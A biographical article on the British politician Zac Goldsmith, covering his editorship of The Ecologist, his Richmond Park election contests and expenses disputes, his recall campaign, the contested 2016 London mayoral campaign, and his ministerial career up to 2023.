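# Zac Goldsmith: environmental journalist, Conservative politician and campaigner on AI risk

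## The Ecologist and the move into Conservative politics, 1997 to 2010

Zac Goldsmith, born in London in 1975, is a British politician and former environmental journalist. He edited the magazine The Ecologist, sat in both houses of Parliament as a Conservative and served as a minister until 2023. Since late 2025 he has backed a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, until someone can show that it is controllable. He had by then campaigned on the environment for some twenty-five years, part of that time from inside government.

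A member of Parliament (MP) represents one constituency in the elected House of Commons. A life peer sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, for life and cannot pass on the title. A Minister of State is a middle-ranking UK minister, above a Parliamentary Under-Secretary and below a Secretary of State.

### Route into environmental work

Goldsmith is the son of the billionaire businessman James Goldsmith and the nephew of Edward "Teddy" Goldsmith, who founded the magazine The Ecologist in 1970. His father gave him *Ancient Futures*, by the environmentalist Helena Norberg-Hodge, with an inscription calling it the most important book he would ever read. The book describes what economic development did to Ladakh, a remote part of northern India, after Norberg-Hodge visited in the 1970s. According to Prospect's *Zac on track* (2009), Goldsmith sought out Norberg-Hodge and adopted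 a "deep green" outlook from her and his uncle, protective of wild nature and tribal societies and suspicious of capitalism and globalisation.

He did not go to university. From 1995 to 1996 he worked in California for Redefining Progress, a think tank. For the next two years he worked as a researcher at Norberg-Hodge's International Society for Ecology and Culture. During that time he lived in Ladakh for six months, studying traditional ways of life and helping to run an education programme for tourists.

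### Editing The Ecologist

The Ecologist, which Goldsmith joined in 1997, was well known but had few readers. In 1972 it had devoted a whole issue to *A Blueprint for Survival*, a manifesto for a decentralised and largely deindustrialised society, which sold more than 750,000 copies as a paperback and inspired the party that became the Greens. Later issues criticised big dams, the World Bank, nuclear power and industrial farming. By its own account, the magazine consistently applied "systems" thinking, which looks for links between problems that specialists treat separately, and preferred to tackle global problems locally.

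The Ecologist's editorial team left in 1997 after a political split with Edward Goldsmith, who brought in Norberg-Hodge's society to run the magazine. Zac Goldsmith started as reviews editor and became editor in 1998, at 23, without a salary. He moved the office to London and put a good deal of money into the magazine. It had been close to an academic journal, but on 28 March 2000 he relaunched it as a current-affairs magazine for newsstands.

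The magazine's circulation roughly trebled over Goldsmith's editorship. Wasley's 2007 article for The Independent, *The Ecologist*, put sales at 10,000 when Goldsmith took over, double that by 2003 and above 30,000 by 2007. Profiles often credit the relaunch with the trebling, which overstates how quickly sales grew.

The most famous issue he edited, "The Monsanto Files" (September/October 1998), predates the new format. According to ZNetwork's summary, it attacked the American biotechnology company Monsanto over its links to Agent Orange, PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), a genetically engineered growth hormone for cattle and "terminator" seed. The Prince of Wales contributed an article. Penwells, the Cornish firm that had printed the magazine for a quarter of a century, shredded all 14,000 copies before they reached the shops.

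English libel law made printers liable along with publishers, and Penwells was frightened. In Lilliston's account, *Shredding "The Ecologist"*, the printer rang Goldsmith, then co-editor, the day before publication, and he replied that the magazine had checked the issue thoroughly. Penwells then asked the magazine to get a promise from Monsanto's lawyers that the company would sue only the editors, the editorial board and the owners. Monsanto refused, and the copies were shredded the next day. Monsanto's head of corporate communications told Lilliston that the company first heard of the affair from The Guardian, which is hard to reconcile with its side having already refused the request. Still, nobody has shown that Monsanto made a threat, and Wasley's later statement that the company "was behind" the pulping goes further than the evidence. Goldsmith complained that such a company could "bring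 about a near-censorship with little more than its reputation".

Three large distributors, including WHSmith, also refused to handle the issue. A small London printer eventually produced it, and it became the magazine's best seller and was translated into six languages.

Accounts differ on when Goldsmith stopped editing *The Ecologist*. Reports in January 2006 said he was stepping down to work on Conservative policy, but *The changing face of the environment* (2006), an editorial from that May, still named him as editor. In *Statement of witness Zac Goldsmith*, evidently from 2008, he says he left the role the previous year, after the party had picked him to fight a seat. Jeremy Smith edited a single issue, and Pat Thomas took over in June 2007. Goldsmith stayed on as director and told Press Gazette, for *New editor for Ecologist as Goldsmith focusses on politics* (2007), that his stepping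 back would help the magazine keep its independence.

### Localism, corporations and precaution

*Time for Tories to turn Green* (2003), which Goldsmith wrote for The Spectator two years before joining the Conservative Party, is the fullest short statement of his early politics. It opens by criticising fellow environmentalists. Activists who scream at motorists for killing the planet lose votes, he wrote, and blame the wrong people, because commuters have no choice when all the jobs are in the city. He instead blamed subsidies, trade rules and a planning regime that favoured very large firms.

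Most of his examples came from food. He wrote that two traders controlled 80 per cent of the world's grain trade, four chains controlled British food retailing, and a fifth of farmers collected 80 per cent of direct subsidies. He therefore attributed rural decline to policy rather than to the natural working of a market. He also objected to the World Trade Organisation because it could overturn national or regional rules that got in the way of big business. The article is weaker on health, where Goldsmith blamed "powerful corporations" for rising cancer rates without offering evidence.

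He took these ideas to the Conservatives because he thought the party's traditionalists wanted neither big government nor big business and had not noticed that the two went together. He urged them to adopt local referendums on supermarkets, roads and airports, to put public money into domestic food production, and to renegotiate trade treaties. He also wanted them to adopt the precautionary principle, which he defined as the assumption that "new technologies are guilty until they are proved innocent", because he thought the market was moving far ahead of the science. Under that principle, a company would have to show that a product was safe before selling it, whereas usually the public or a regulator has to show that it does harm. He named no technology in the article, but his campaigns in those years included genetically modified food and nuclear energy.

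By the time Atlantic published his book *The Constant Economy* in September 2009, Goldsmith had changed some of his views. Prospect reported that he still opposed nuclear power and genetically modified crops but now believed that market mechanisms and ordinary public policy could avert environmental disaster, a change he credited partly to his work for the Conservatives. *The Constant Economy* proposes taxes on domestic flights to pay for railways, and penalties for polluting cars. He remained a localist, and the book also proposes letting petitions trigger local votes on planning decisions.

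In his witness statement of 2008, Goldsmith, by then a parliamentary candidate, extended his argument about democracy to defend the Greenpeace protesters who had targeted Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station, in October 2007. He wrote that British voters get one chance every 1,500 days or so to replace a government and have almost no say in between. Meanwhile, he argued, ministers called climate change a grave threat but planned for more coal and runways. He thought direct action was right in those conditions as long as it did not endanger national security or anyone's life or health. He also criticised the Labour government for raising the price of dirty choices without lowering the price of clean ones, and for treating the Confederation of British Industry as the only voice of business.

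### The Quality of Life Policy Group

David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, after the party's third election defeat in a row, and made the environment part of his effort to change its image. Within days he set up the Quality of Life Policy Group, one of six bodies meant to recommend policies to the party's leadership. John Gummer, a former Environment Secretary, chaired it. IEMA's *New Tory leader takes on climate challenge* (2005) reports that his deputy was Goldsmith, whom the party had just accepted onto its list of approved candidates, and that Goldsmith's job was to meet environmental groups. Goldsmith called the appointment "an invitation to be radical".

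The group ran eight working groups and drew on nearly 500 contributors, by the count in the Quality of Life Policy Group's *Quality Of Life Challenge 2007* (2007). It published its report, *Blueprint for a Green Economy*, on 13 September 2007, at nearly 550 pages. Its main proposals were these:

- a moratorium on airport expansion, including a rethink of the third runway planned for Heathrow
- value added tax (VAT) on domestic flights, which would put about £29 on a return from London to Manchester, with money going to the railways
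- a "showroom tax" on new cars that rose with their emissions, and tax relief for the cleanest
- rebates on stamp duty (the tax on buying a house) and council tax for people who made their homes more energy-efficient
- an 80 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, where the government had committed itself to 60 per cent

The group also wanted measures of national progress alongside GDP, and suggested that councils might make out-of-town supermarkets charge for parking. The minor parking proposal drew much of the criticism.

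The report drew criticism from inside and outside the party. David Wilshire, a Conservative MP whose constituency included Heathrow, said that the party could not "price people out of flying", and some traditionalists called the report's language about the burdens of material gain anti-Conservative, according to The Independent's *Cameron 'drops controversial green pledges'*. Labour's Andy Burnham said the Conservatives' sums did not add up. EasyJet's chief executive objected that domestic flights were already heavily taxed and that rail was no substitute for reaching Northern Ireland or Scotland. Sian Berry of the Green Party thought the taxes would hurt the poor and the proposals as a whole were too timid, as BBC News reported in *Tory group backs new flight tax*. Perhaps the most awkward criticism came from Chris Huhne, the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman, who pointed out that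 another of Cameron's policy groups had just called for more roads and runways. Simon Wolfson, a co-author of that group's report and the chief executive of the retailer Next, attacked the parking charges in Retail Week's *Wolfson slams motion to charge for car parking*.

In *Zac answers back*, which he sent to the website openDemocracy, Goldsmith denied that the group wanted to ban plasma televisions or tax holidays, and insisted that cuts elsewhere would balance each new tax. He wrote that the flight tax would apply only to domestic routes that trains could cover in a similar time. The BBC's summary of the proposals also included short-haul trips to Europe, so hostile reporters were not solely to blame for the confusion. Goldsmith replied to Berry in *Zac responds to Sian Berry* (2007) that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and WWF had all welcomed the report. Greenpeace had praised the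 airport moratorium and the plans for local energy generation, but thought the support for large-scale renewables, especially onshore wind, was too weak.

The public seems to have objected to the proposals less than the politicians did. An Ipsos MORI poll that month found that Britons backed the green taxes by six to one and a halt to airport expansion by 49 per cent to 20.

The report did not bind Cameron, who said that "much" of it would go into the manifesto but later dropped most of its proposed taxes. At the party conference that autumn George Osborne, the party's economic spokesman, rejected the parking charges, and the leadership also dropped VAT on domestic flights, as TransportXtra reported in *Tories reject green parking proposals*. The following June, with petrol prices rising, Cameron withdrew his support for higher road tax on polluting cars. His allies told Grice that it was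 the wrong time to "clobber the motorist" (*Cameron drops support for 'green' road tax*, 2008). The pledge against a third runway at Heathrow lasted, and Goldsmith's opposition to that runway would later shape his career. He maintained in 2008 that many of the recommendations had become party policy. Many may have, but most of the taxes that made the report distinctive were gone. Prospect judged that he had taken the blame for the bad headlines and was outside Cameron's inner circle.

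### Richmond Park and the tax dispute

Cameron put Goldsmith on his "A-list" of favoured candidates in May 2006. Goldsmith passed up a safe seat in East Hampshire, where he had no roots, and in March 2007 won the Conservative selection for Richmond Park, the part of south-west London where he grew up. The local party chose its candidate by open primary, in which residents can vote even if they don't belong to the party. The sitting MP, Susan Kramer, was a Liberal Democrat with a majority of more than 3,000.

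He put his localism into practice there almost at once. When Sainsbury's planned a store in Barnes, he organised a residents' referendum through the Electoral Reform Society. Turnout was 61.6 per cent, and 85 per cent of voters, more than 4,000 people, opposed the store. Sainsbury's revised its application and opened the store anyway. The vote had no legal force, which was his objection to planning law.

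His finances caused more trouble. In 2008 it emerged that he had spent about £90,000 of his own money on the campaign, and that some £7,000 of donations to his local party were made during a few weeks when he was not on the electoral register. In November 2009, The Sunday Times reported that he was "non-domiciled" for tax. Domicile is legally separate from residence, and Davies explains in *What Zac Goldsmith's non-dom status row can teach us about offshore gains* (2016) that everyone initially inherits it from their father. Goldsmith's came from his father, James Goldsmith, and meant that he did not have to pay British tax on offshore earnings. The newspaper also reported that companies in the Cayman Islands owned his house in Richmond and his farm in Devon.

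The story was damaging because Cameron's party was promising a £25,000 annual levy on people with non-dom status. Lord Oakeshott, a Liberal Democrat Treasury spokesman, said Goldsmith was unfit to sit in Parliament. Goldsmith called the charge of dodging tax defamatory. He told Churcher and Hughes, for *Few benefits of non-dom status, says Goldsmith* (2009), that he had always chosen to be tax resident in the UK, and that virtually all his income came into the country and he paid full tax on it. He said the status had brought him "very few benefits" and he had already decided to give it up. The reply they reported did not mention the Cayman companies. He gave up the status within days.

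In December Huhne, by now his party's home affairs spokesman, estimated the benefit at about £580,000 a year, or nearly £6 million over a decade. Goldsmith dismissed the figure as "fantasy". It depended almost wholly on a guess about how much of his income escaped British tax. Readers of Lib Dem Voice, a party blog, worked out in the comments that Huhne had taken a reported fortune of £200 million, assumed a return of 5 per cent, and assumed that a fifth of the resulting income went untaxed in Britain. If the share was 1 per cent, which would fit Goldsmith's "virtually all", the same method gives around £29,000 a year. Huhne challenged Goldsmith to publish his tax returns and offered to publish his own. Without the returns, outsiders could not check either man's account.

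## MP for Richmond Park, the mayoral election and the Heathrow resignation, 2010 to 2019

Goldsmith won Richmond Park from the Liberal Democrat Susan Kramer on 6 May 2010 with a majority of 4,091. Nationally, the Conservatives fell short of a majority and formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. Goldsmith fought the constituency four more times, once at a by-election, which is held when a seat falls vacant between general elections. His main opponent was a Liberal Democrat every time.

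| Election | Stood as | Main opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Conservative | Susan Kramer | Won by 4,091 |
| May 2015 | Conservative | Robin Meltzer | Won by 23,015 |
| December 2016 (by-election) | Independent | Sarah Olney | Lost by 1,872 |
| June 2017 | Conservative | Sarah Olney | Won by 45 |
| December 2019 | Conservative | Sarah Olney | Lost by 7,766 |

### The 2010 spending inquiry

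Electoral law limits what a candidate may spend, with a separate limit for the last few weeks, known as the short campaign. In Richmond Park that limit was £11,003, and Goldsmith declared £10,783. In July 2010 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Channel 4 News examined his invoices and questioned how he had stayed under the limit.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *Questions over Zac Goldsmith's election expenses* (2010) that his campaign's invoices were much larger than the sums he declared. The campaign spent about £2,800 on 600 signs and declared £262. It had charged part of the cost to the Conservatives' council candidates, who were standing at the same time, although the signs all appeared to carry Goldsmith's name and face. Jackets with "I back Zac" stickers cost £2,168, but the campaign declared only £170, leaving out the jackets themselves and any unused stickers.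 It also deducted more than £2,500 for 62,000 leaflets it said it had not used. Keith Ewing, an expert on political funding, thought it would be hard to argue that a poster showing only one candidate was promoting another. Goldsmith's agent said the campaign had been scrupulous, and the Conservative Party said other candidates' returns contained similar deductions.

Goldsmith defended himself in a heated live interview with the Channel 4 presenter Jon Snow, then complained to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, that Channel 4 News had treated him unfairly. Ofcom cleared the programme, as the Bureau reported in *Zac Goldsmith loses Ofcom battle over election expenses investigation* (2011).

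The Electoral Commission announced its conclusions in December 2010 in a statement reproduced in the Bureau's *Zac Goldsmith* (2010). It found that the campaign might have under-reported its short-campaign spending by at least £1,185, which would have put it £966 over the limit. It also found that the campaign had not followed its guidance when sharing costs with the council candidates. The Commission could not impose a penalty or decide whether anyone had committed an offence, so it had only to decide whether to refer the matter to the police. It chose not to, because the possible overspend was small, it had no evidence that anyone had meant to evade the rules, and spending over the whole campaign was below £35,000 against a combined limit of £39,856. It wrote to Goldsmith and his agent to express its concern.

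Goldsmith's spokesman called the rules "horribly complicated" and welcomed the finding that total spending was several thousand pounds under the limit. The finding was correct, but the law also sets a limit for each period, and the possible breach concerned the short period.

### Letting voters recall an MP

Goldsmith had complained in his 2008 statement defending the Kingsnorth protesters that voters have almost no say between elections. In Parliament he campaigned for recall, a procedure that lets constituents remove an MP mid-term. The main parties had all promised some version of it after the MPs' expenses scandal of 2009, and the coalition agreement included it. The dispute was over who could start the process.

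Under the government's bill, summarised in UK Parliament's *Recall of MPs Act 2015* (2015), a petition could open only if an MP received a prison sentence or the Commons suspended the MP for at least 21 sitting days. If 10 per cent of constituents then signed within eight weeks, the seat would fall vacant. Goldsmith sponsored a bill of his own, UK Parliament's *Recall of Elected Representatives Bill* (2014), and that October he and about 80 other MPs tried to amend the government's. Their scheme did away with the conditions about prison and suspension, and left the decision to voters in three stages:

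1. Five per cent of the constituency's voters sign a notice of intent within a month.
2. Twenty per cent, or about 14,000 people, sign a petition in person within eight weeks.
3. The constituency votes yes or no on recalling the MP, and a majority for yes brings a by-election.

Goldsmith told the Commons on 27 October 2014 that only six MPs in the past quarter of a century would have qualified for recall under the government's plan, and that four of those had resigned anyway. He also objected that 10 per cent of constituents could throw out an MP whom the other 90 per cent adored (Parallel Parliament, *Recall of MPs Bill Debate*, 2014). This objection was a little unfair, because an MP who loses the seat through a petition can stand in the by-election, where the other 90 per cent could vote for them (explanatory notes to the *Recall of MPs Act 2015*, 2015).

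Most objections to his own scheme reflected a fear that campaigners would hound MPs over policy. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, asked about frontbenchers who could not speak out against an unpopular local project such as the HS2 railway. Goldsmith replied that the 500 emails some MPs had received about badger culls, or the 400 about equal marriage, were nowhere near 14,000 signatures made in person at a town hall. He also said recall was very rare in the United States. Labour's Kevan Jones disputed this, citing 150 recall elections there in 2011, but Goldsmith thought Jones was counting attempts.

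Crispin Blunt, another Conservative, said that the Liberal Democrats had broken their promise on student finance for the sake of stable government, and that MPs ought to be free to do that. Goldsmith replied that under a recall system the party would not have made the promise. He accepted that some betrayals should cost an MP the seat, and gave his own position as an example. He had promised his constituents that he would disown his party, and if necessary trigger a by-election, to stop a third runway at Heathrow. He did not think he should have been able to change sides straight after the election "with impunity".

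MPs rejected his amendment in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. BBC News' *MP recall* gives the result as 340 to 166, while TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2014) lists 338 noes. Conservatives split 110 for and 135 against. Only 40 Labour MPs, including Jeremy Corbyn, and three Liberal Democrats backed him. In *Recall* (2014), on his website, Goldsmith accused the majority of "a frightening contempt for voters" and said the alternative was so restrictive "as to be meaningless".

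Goldsmith underestimated how much MPs and voters would use the Recall of MPs Act. Before passing it, Parliament cut the qualifying suspension to ten sitting days and added a third trigger for MPs convicted over false expenses claims. Queen Mary University of London's *Recall* counts more than ten cases since then in which a petition opened or an MP resigned expecting one, including Boris Johnson's. But voters still cannot start a recall themselves, and the Act does not let them recall an MP for breaking a central promise or never turning up to Parliament, the cases Goldsmith cared about most.

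### The mayoral candidate

Goldsmith won 34,404 votes at the 2015 general election, according to UK Parliament's *2015 General Election*. His majority rose to 23,015, the biggest increase of any MP that year. The increase reflected the collapse of the Liberal Democrats after five years in coalition as well as his own popularity. His share of the vote rose by 8.5 points, while theirs fell by 23.5.

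He had earlier ruled out running for mayor of London, saying people had had "quite enough of white male Etonians". In June 2015 he changed his mind and paid for a postal ballot asking his 77,000 constituents for permission to run, which most of those who replied gave. Tim Donovan, the BBC's London political editor, wrote in *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* that holding such a ballot took both an acute sense of accountability and the wealth to afford its estimated £60,000 cost.

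That October he won the Conservative primary with 6,514 of 9,227 votes, well ahead of Syed Kamall, Stephen Greenhalgh and Andrew Boff. Anyone on the electoral roll could register to take part for £1, but few did. Labour's contest, won by the MP Sadiq Khan, drew 87,884 voters. Some Conservatives called for an inquiry into their party's process.

Housing was the main policy issue. Goldsmith promised to raise building from 21,350 homes in the year to September 2015 to 50,000 a year by 2020, and Khan promised at least 80,000, according to BBC News' *Zac Goldsmith pledges to double house-building in London*. Goldsmith wanted to give Londoners the first chance to buy new homes and to keep a "significant proportion" for rent. He rejected a single affordable-housing target for every site because former industrial land often needs costly decontamination or new infrastructure before building can start,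 according to Pinsent Masons' *Conservative mayor candidate pledges to increase transparency of viability assessments*. Labour's Seema Malhotra called the plan "lightweight" and said it did not even mention affordable housing.

He tied housing to transport. In his manifesto, published by the Conservative Party, he ruled out building on the green belt, the protected land around the city, and argued that London had plenty of disused sites that better railways would make viable. He said one proposed line, Crossrail 2, could allow 200,000 homes to be built. He also promised to start the Night Tube, bring suburban trains under the mayor's control and set tougher pollution rules for lorries, all without raising the mayor's share of council tax. In MayorWatch's *Zac Goldsmith pledges to create 500,000 new jobs for London workers*, he said Khan's promise to freeze fares would leave a "£1.9 billion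 black hole" in transport investment.

The manifesto shows how far Goldsmith had moved since his 2003 Spectator article. In it he boasted of always voting for lower corporation tax and "sensible deregulation". He was still somewhat suspicious of large firms, and planned to break up City Hall contracts so that small businesses could bid for them. Khan also opposed a third runway at Heathrow, so the cause most closely associated with Goldsmith gave him little advantage.

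### The campaign against Sadiq Khan

Goldsmith hired the firm of Lynton Crosby, the Conservatives' election strategist, to run the campaign. One campaign leaflet described Khan, who is Muslim, as "radical and divisive". Khan called this "divisive dog whistle" politics, meaning a message that sounds harmless but conveys prejudice to those inclined to hear it. Goldsmith denied this, saying in BBC News' *Zac Goldsmith accuses Sadiq Khan of 'playing race card'* that he had been referring to the "extraordinarily radical" changes in Labour under Corbyn, whom Khan had nominated for leader. He said Khan was "playing with fire". According to HuffPost UK's *Zac Goldsmith accuses Sadiq Khan of playing the race card*, the presenter Sarah Montague challenged him on BBC radio for using the word "radical" about a Muslim candidate amid heavy coverage of Islamist terrorism. He repeated that he meant Labour's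 direction.

The campaign also sent different leaflets to different ethnic groups. Those for Indian and Sri Lankan voters warned of a Labour tax on family jewellery and noted that Goldsmith had met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on his visit to Britain, while literature for Sikhs talked about protecting the Golden Temple, the New Statesman (2016) reported. In a letter to a British-born Tamil, quoted in WGBH's *David Cameron targets ethnic division* (2016), Goldsmith wrote that "far too often Tamil households are targeted for burglary" because they own gold. Binita Mehta, leader of the Conservative group on Watford council, warned that such material risked seeming "stereotypical and patronising". Goldsmith defended the material, MayorWatch reported in *Goldsmith forced to defend stereotypical and patronising campaign flyers*.

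The argument grew harsher in April and May. According to the New Statesman, Labour's Yvette Cooper wrote that the dog whistle was becoming "a full blown racist scream", and a party spokesperson called the Conservatives' rhetoric "nasty and divisive". The Conservatives answered that it was "utterly predictable" for Labour to label opponents racist, and that Labour had done the same to Boris Johnson in 2008. Baroness Warsi, a former Conservative chair and the first Muslim woman in the cabinet, criticised Goldsmith over an article he wrote that appeared with a picture of the London bus destroyed in the 2005 terrorist attacks. Khan also attacked Goldsmith personally, saying that he had never finished anything he started and had held one proper job before Parliament, which his uncle gave him.

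Khan won in May by 57 per cent to 43 after second preferences, a margin of 315,529 votes. Warsi said an "appalling" campaign had "lost us the election" and cost the party its credibility on race and religion, ITV News reported in *Warsi* (2016). Boff, who had finished last in the Conservative primary, thought the campaign "mostly good" but said it had equated conservative religious views with sympathy for terrorism. He rejected the term "dog whistle" because "everybody could hear this", ConservativeHome reported in *Boff attacks Goldsmith's campaign* (2016).

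Goldsmith's sister Jemima said the campaign did not reflect the man she knew, and the former Chancellor Ken Clarke suggested that the media or "some misguided advisor" was responsible, according to The Independent. Crosby's firm may well have devised the strategy, but Goldsmith put his name to letters and defended the leaflets in public, so he cannot have been a bystander. His explanation of the word "radical" is plausible, since he attacked Khan's ties to Corbyn throughout, but it does not account for the repeated attempts to link Khan to Islamist extremists. It is much less clear whether any of this decided the result, as Warsi believed, because London had favoured Labour at the general election a year earlier.

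### The Heathrow resignation

Goldsmith had opposed a third runway at Heathrow since at least the 2007 proposal for an airport moratorium, and he said in 2014 that this was largely why he had won his seat. The airport lies a few miles west of Richmond Park, where flight paths are a major issue. In June 2012 he told the BBC that he would not stand as a Conservative at the next election if the party supported expansion.

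The pledge became urgent in July 2015, when the government's Airports Commission, led by the economist Howard Davies, recommended the runway. Goldsmith said Davies had settled on his answer before starting the three-year study, and Davies accused him of lying. During the mayoral campaign Goldsmith said he was confident that Cameron's government would reject the plan, but that he would resign and force a by-election if it did not.

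Cameron resigned after the referendum of June 2016, in which Britain voted to leave the European Union, and Theresa May replaced him. On 25 October her government announced that it would support a third runway. Goldsmith gave up his seat the same day and stood for it again as an independent. He had argued in the recall debate that an MP elected on a promise should answer to the voters when it fails, and he was now applying that rule to himself.

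The Conservatives chose not to oppose him. Local members reportedly sympathised with him, and an official candidate might have split the vote and let the Liberal Democrats win. It was the first time since 1963 that the party had left one of its own seats uncontested at a by-election. An early poll by BMG Research suggests that the decision widened his lead over Olney, which was 56 per cent to 29 without an official Conservative in the race and 34 to 24 with one.

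The plan was weak because voters could oppose the runway without voting for Goldsmith, since the Liberal Democrats opposed it too. Olney, an accountant who had joined the party the year before, could agree with him about Heathrow and campaign on Brexit, where most of the constituency's voters disagreed with him. Goldsmith, whose father had founded the Referendum Party in the 1990s, had said in 2015 that he would vote to leave the EU unless it made major reforms, and he backed Leave in 2016. The political scientist Chris Hanretty has estimated that about 72 per cent of Richmond Park's voters chose Remain. When BMG asked residents for the main issue, 25 per cent named Brexit, 22 per cent Goldsmith's record and views, and 21 per cent Heathrow.

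The Greens stood aside for Olney, as did the Women's Equality Party, which cited Goldsmith's "racist" campaigning against Khan. The UK Independence Party, which had campaigned for Brexit, endorsed Goldsmith, which can't have helped him in such a strongly pro-European seat. Labour stood, but its vote fell to 1,515.

Olney won on 1 December by 20,510 votes to 18,638. Compared with the 2015 general election, the Liberal Democrats gained 9,121 votes, almost exactly the sum of Labour's losses and the 2015 vote of the Greens, who did not stand this time. Goldsmith lost 15,766 votes, and turnout fell by 23 points. The totals do not show how individuals voted, but they are consistent with Labour and Green supporters backing Olney while many of Goldsmith's supporters stayed at home.

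### Return in 2017 and defeat in 2019

May called a general election for June 2017, and the local Conservatives chose Goldsmith as their candidate again. He had broken with the party over the Heathrow runway six months earlier. In 2012 he had said he would not stand as a Conservative if the government supported the runway, and May's government still did. Critics could fairly say that he had gone back on his word, although he had resigned as promised and lost his seat as a result. He beat Olney by 45 votes, one of the five narrowest results in the country.

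Goldsmith joined Boris Johnson's government as a minister in July 2019. Shortly before the next election campaign, he sent constituents a letter using publicly funded stationery and postage. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards later found that the letter was party-political and broke the rules. Goldsmith accepted the finding and agreed to repay £8,954.33.

On 12 December Olney won the seat back from Goldsmith with a majority of 7,766, even though the Conservatives won their largest share of the national vote since 1979. Johnson's promise to complete Brexit was popular in much of England but deeply unpopular in Richmond Park. Goldsmith has not sat in the Commons since, although a life peerage allowed him to stay in the government.

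## Minister, peer and the 2023 resignation, 2019 to 2025

Goldsmith spent just under four years as a minister, under Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak. He began in both the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) and the Department for International Development (DFID), and ended in the Foreign Office. The dates and titles below come from UK Parliament's *Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park* and UK government's *Lord Goldsmith*.

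| From | Prime minister | Post | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2019 | Johnson | Parliamentary Under-Secretary | Defra and DFID |
| 10 September 2019 | Johnson | Minister of State, attending Cabinet | Defra and DFID |
| 13 February 2020 | Johnson | Minister of State, with the Pacific added to his brief | Defra, DFID and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office |
| 2 September 2020 | Johnson | Minister of State for the Pacific and the environment | Defra and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) |
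| September 2022 | Truss | Minister of State for Asia, energy, climate and environment | FCDO |
| October 2022 | Sunak | Minister of State for overseas territories, the Commonwealth, energy, climate and environment | FCDO |

DFID merged with the Foreign Office to form the FCDO. Goldsmith left Defra on 22 September 2022, soon after Truss became prime minister. He never held a post there under Sunak, but much of his later quarrel with Sunak was about Defra's work.

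### A seat in the Lords

Goldsmith lost his Richmond Park seat in December 2019 but stayed in government. By convention, UK ministers sit in one of the two houses of Parliament, but a prime minister can recommend a minister who loses their seat for a life peerage. A week after the election, Downing Street confirmed Goldsmith in both his posts, without a salary, and announced that the Queen would make him a peer. PoliticsHome's *Zac Goldsmith handed peerage after losing seat* noted that he was already attending the weekly Cabinet meetings. The peerage took effect on 7 January 2020, and he took the oath six days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Introduction* (2020).

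Johnson did the same for Nicky Morgan, the culture secretary, but she had chosen not to stand again, whereas Goldsmith had lost his seat. Labour's Jon Trickett said Johnson had "ignored the voters of Richmond Park" to create "jobs for mates", and Olney accused him of rewarding "cronies". ITV News' *Zac Goldsmith's tweet on 'seedy' peerage system comes back to haunt him* (2019) reported that Johnson's partner, Carrie Symonds, had worked on Goldsmith's mayoral campaign. The Electoral Reform Society told Merrick (2019), in *Zac Goldsmith to be awarded peerage and place in House of Lords*, that the chamber should not be an "absurd insurance policy for trounced MPs". Johnson's spokesman replied that Goldsmith had been doing "an excellent and committed job".

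The Muslim Council of Britain objected to the appointment because of the 2016 campaign against Sadiq Khan. Its secretary general, Harun Khan, said the appointment showed that the government both accepted and rewarded racism, according to Geo News' *Racism concerns raised over Zac Goldsmith's appointment in Lords*.

Critics also found a tweet from July 2012 in which Goldsmith complained of "seedy lists of party apparatchiks appointed by power hungry party leaders". City A.M.'s *Downing Street defends Zac Goldsmith peerage and cabinet role* reported that Downing Street would not discuss it. Goldsmith was attacking the coalition's House of Lords Reform Bill, which would have replaced most peers with members elected from party lists for single terms of 15 years. Most coverage treated the tweet as an attack on peerages, but he had not condemned the system that later appointed him. However, he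 also complained that the people on these lists would be "insulated from any democratic pressure", and a life peer is more insulated than any member the bill would have created. Staying in office through a peerage was therefore awkward for a politician who had spent years arguing that voters should be able to dismiss their representatives.

Kerry McCarthy, a Labour MP and former shadow environment secretary, defended the appointment. She believed Goldsmith was committed to keeping up environmental standards after Brexit and was glad he would still be there to do it, but she did not answer the objection that the appointment was undemocratic.

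Goldsmith gave a similar answer in his maiden speech in the Lords on 23 January, during a debate on fisheries. He admitted that his appointment "wasn't everyone's cup of tea" and quoted a rival who had called him a "turd that won't flush". He then said that people fighting to protect the planet were cheered to have another voice in Parliament, The New European reported. Two weeks later he told peers that the government would not compromise on environmental, animal welfare or food standards in trade negotiations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Deals* (2020).

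### Forests, oceans and aid

Goldsmith's best-known work as a minister was on forests. In November 2021, Britain hosted the COP26 United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, where more than 100 governments promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. In his resignation letter, reproduced in Mitchell (2023), *Read Zac Goldsmith’s resignation letter in full*, he wrote that the commitments from countries, philanthropists and businesses would put nature on the road to recovery "if delivered". He also quoted the Tropical Forest Alliance, which had predicted, before anyone could know whether governments would keep their promises, that people would look back on the day as the turning point for deforestation.

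The letter is the fullest account of what he thought he had achieved, and it lists a good deal more:

- a global goal, agreed in Montreal in 2022, to protect 30 per cent of land and ocean by 2030
- an agreement on new laws to protect the high seas
- a promise from the main G7 donors to align their aid with nature as well as with the Paris climate goals
- two new funds, one for wildlife corridors between countries and one for marine protection
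- an expanded Blue Belt programme, which by his account fully protected an area of ocean larger than India around the UK's overseas territories

Negotiators from many countries produced the first three, and Goldsmith mostly wrote "we", but he claimed personal credit for the Blue Belt's growth. He also wrote that Britain had helped bring about agreement for a new global treaty on plastic pollution, although at that stage governments had agreed only to negotiate one.

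He also listed "new laws" that stopped Britain importing crops grown on illegally deforested land. The Environment Act 2021 gave ministers the power to do this, but the ban needed further regulations, which the government had not made when he resigned.

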